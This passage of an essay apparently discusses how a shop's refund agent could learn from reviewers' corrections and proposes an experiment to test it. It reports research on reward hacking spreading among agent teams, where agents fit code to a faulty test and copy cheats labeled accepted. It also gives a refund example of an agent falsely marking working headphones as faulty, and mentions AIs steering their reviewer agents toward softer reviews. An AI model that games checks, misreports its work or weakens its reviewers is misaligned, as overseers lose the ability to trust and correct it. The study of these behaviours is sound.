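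The agent can also apply a reason too broadly. The same sentence might lead it to accept the return of a birthday present in June after 50 days, which the shop never intended. The employee should add a limit, such as "this doesn't apply to gifts at other times of year", and mark whether she is stating policy or her own view.

*Teaching Claude Why* also suggests that hasty notes may teach a model little. To make the advice examples, Claude drafted an answer under an instruction to follow the constitution, then rewrote it while consulting the relevant section. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, harmful choices rose from about 1% to 19%, close to the 22% without any extra training. A six-word comment that an employee writes between two customers may well teach an agent even less than those drafts did, so someone should check her reasons against the policy and rewrite them before the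 shop relies on them.

This inference is indirect. Kutasov and colleagues changed a model's weights with millions of tokens of carefully prepared text, while the shop would probably put a few hundred short reasons in a prompt or a knowledge base. They measured blackmail and sabotage in invented scenarios, which have little in common with a late return. The model may also have learned a lot about why blackmail is wrong before anyone trained it on advice, whereas a model can't already know how the shop treats loyal customers. No domain reviewer took part in their study. Lin and colleagues found that experts' stated criteria can even make a small model's predictions worse. Recording reasons is still sensible because it takes little effort and helps people settle disagreements, but nobody has shown that it makes a company's agent behave better in new situations.

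### Acceptance and rejection within a team of agents

Corrections also reach agents through a shared record of their work. Suppose a shop's software blocks late refunds unless the item is faulty. One agent records a working pair of headphones as faulty, and the late refund goes through. The other agents can read the case, which is marked "accepted".

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied a similar situation in 17 preregistered experiments. Agents had to solve programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code always failed. They were told not to write code to fit the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete, so an agent whose code passed the faulty test had cheated. Agents in teams could also read their teammates' submitted code, usually labeled "accepted" or "rejected".

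Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Among those who saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In one comparison, a sentence explaining that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests was enough to start the cheating. Of the 68 agents who read it, 30 cheated without having seen anyone else do so, compared with 4 of the 68 who did not read it.

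About 80% of the 20,111 agents ran on one OpenAI model, and other models behaved differently. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1 but from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

**Rejecting a cheat only partly deterred other agents from copying it.** In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved 1 of 172 cheats. Of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record, 34% cheated. That is well below 94%, so Vaid's conclusion that rejection "offers little protection" is somewhat too strong. But it is still about five times the rate for agents working alone, and in experiments with automatic labels, most agents copied a cheat marked as rejected. A later note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%.

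Vaid offers two explanations, and both are probably right. The first is that agents treat an "accepted" label as permission to cheat, and they often cited the label in their written reasoning. The second is that the record shows them how to cheat, because it includes working code for a test that can't be passed honestly. If the cheat is labeled "rejected" instead, agents no longer have permission, but they can still see the method.

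The shop should therefore record work as "accepted" only after a check that the agent can't get around, such as an employee's inspection of the returned headphones in the refund example. The shop should also be careful about where it keeps rejected work. An LLM judge benefits from seeing failed examples with explanations, but the agents that handle returns may be better off without access to them. Vaid hasn't yet tested whether removing rejected cheats from the record stops the cheating from spreading.

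Warnings with an explanation worked better when they came early. In one experiment, an honest agent posted a message naming the faulty test and the rule against fitting code to it. After this warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, but 82% did when the record already marked it as accepted. In another experiment without labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two. An employee's explanation will probably help more before the software marks a refund as successful than a week later.

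Cheating carried over unevenly. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they stayed in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbors on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. Starting a fresh agent for each return might therefore limit the spread of bad habits, but it could also lose useful corrections that the notes leave out.

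No person reviewed any of this work, and every task was a programming problem that an agent could pass only by cheating. An employee's rejection might have more effect than a label from a test or an AI reviewer. The shop can't assume that a second agent would review strictly. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports, from experience rather than an experiment, that AIs sometimes give their own reviewer agents instructions that produce less critical reviews.

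### The optimistic case, the sceptical case and how to test them

On the optimistic view, reviewers' reasons can be combined into a general policy. Suppose one employee explains the December rule, another explains why the shop pays the return postage for a faulty item, and a third explains why she apologised for a courier's mistake. After a few hundred such cases, a manager could write a short policy about when customers shouldn't bear the consequences of a problem. A capable agent could then apply it to warranty claims that none of the three had seen, much as a new employee would. The advice experiment is the best support for this view, because reasons from one kind of situation changed conduct in a very different one.

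Sceptics can reply that reviewers explain only the cases they see. Employees who have only ever judged drafts have never had to say when an agent should stop before paying, or whether it may look at a customer's other orders. Given criteria drift, they may not yet have a settled standard for a new power. Anthropic also chose its dilemmas to cover many sections of its constitution, while the shop's corrections cover whatever customers happened to write in about. Training on approval can make this worse by rewarding conduct that only looks right to those reviewers.

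The shop could widen the range of cases its employee reviews. *Broadening the training set for alignment* distinguishes adding new types of decision from adding new contexts for the same decision. The employee could judge invented cases about payment before the agent has access to money. This would weaken the sceptic's objection, but only for situations that someone at the shop had thought of.

An experiment could separate the two views. The shop would take six months of corrections to refund replies and give them to five copies of the same agent in different forms:

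- no corrections;
- the fixes alone;
- the fixes with reviewers' reasons;
- the fixes with a policy that an editor wrote from those reasons;
- the fixes with reasons swapped at random between cases.

The last agent shows whether the reasons themselves help or whether any extra text would. All five agents would work on the same four groups of cases, one for each kind of carry-over, in an isolated copy of the shop's payment and order systems. The shop would judge both what they did and what they wrote.

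The test cases have to be of a kind the corrections didn't cover. *AgentBoundary* (2026), which trained a model to correct an agent's next step, used different families of cases for training and testing. The shop could do the same by leaving every warranty claim out of the corrections and having people who haven't read the corrections write the test cases. Some cases should call for paying promptly, so that an agent can't do well by always asking for permission. Two experts should independently decide the right action for each case before seeing what any agent did.

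If the optimists are right, the agents given reasons or a policy should beat the agent given only fixes on new tasks and new powers, as well as on rewordings. The sceptics would expect that advantage to shrink towards zero as the cases become less familiar. If the two experts often disagree about the new powers, the shop doesn't yet have a standard for its agent to follow and would have to decide on one first.

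The shop would need roughly 290 cases per agent in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 70% to 80% correct. It might need fewer because all the agents would face the same cases. It could also add a sixth agent that has the fixes plus 30 fresh corrections from a short trial of the new power. If that agent did as well as the one with six months of reasons, the shop would do better to spend its employees' time reviewing a trial each time it expands what the agent may do.
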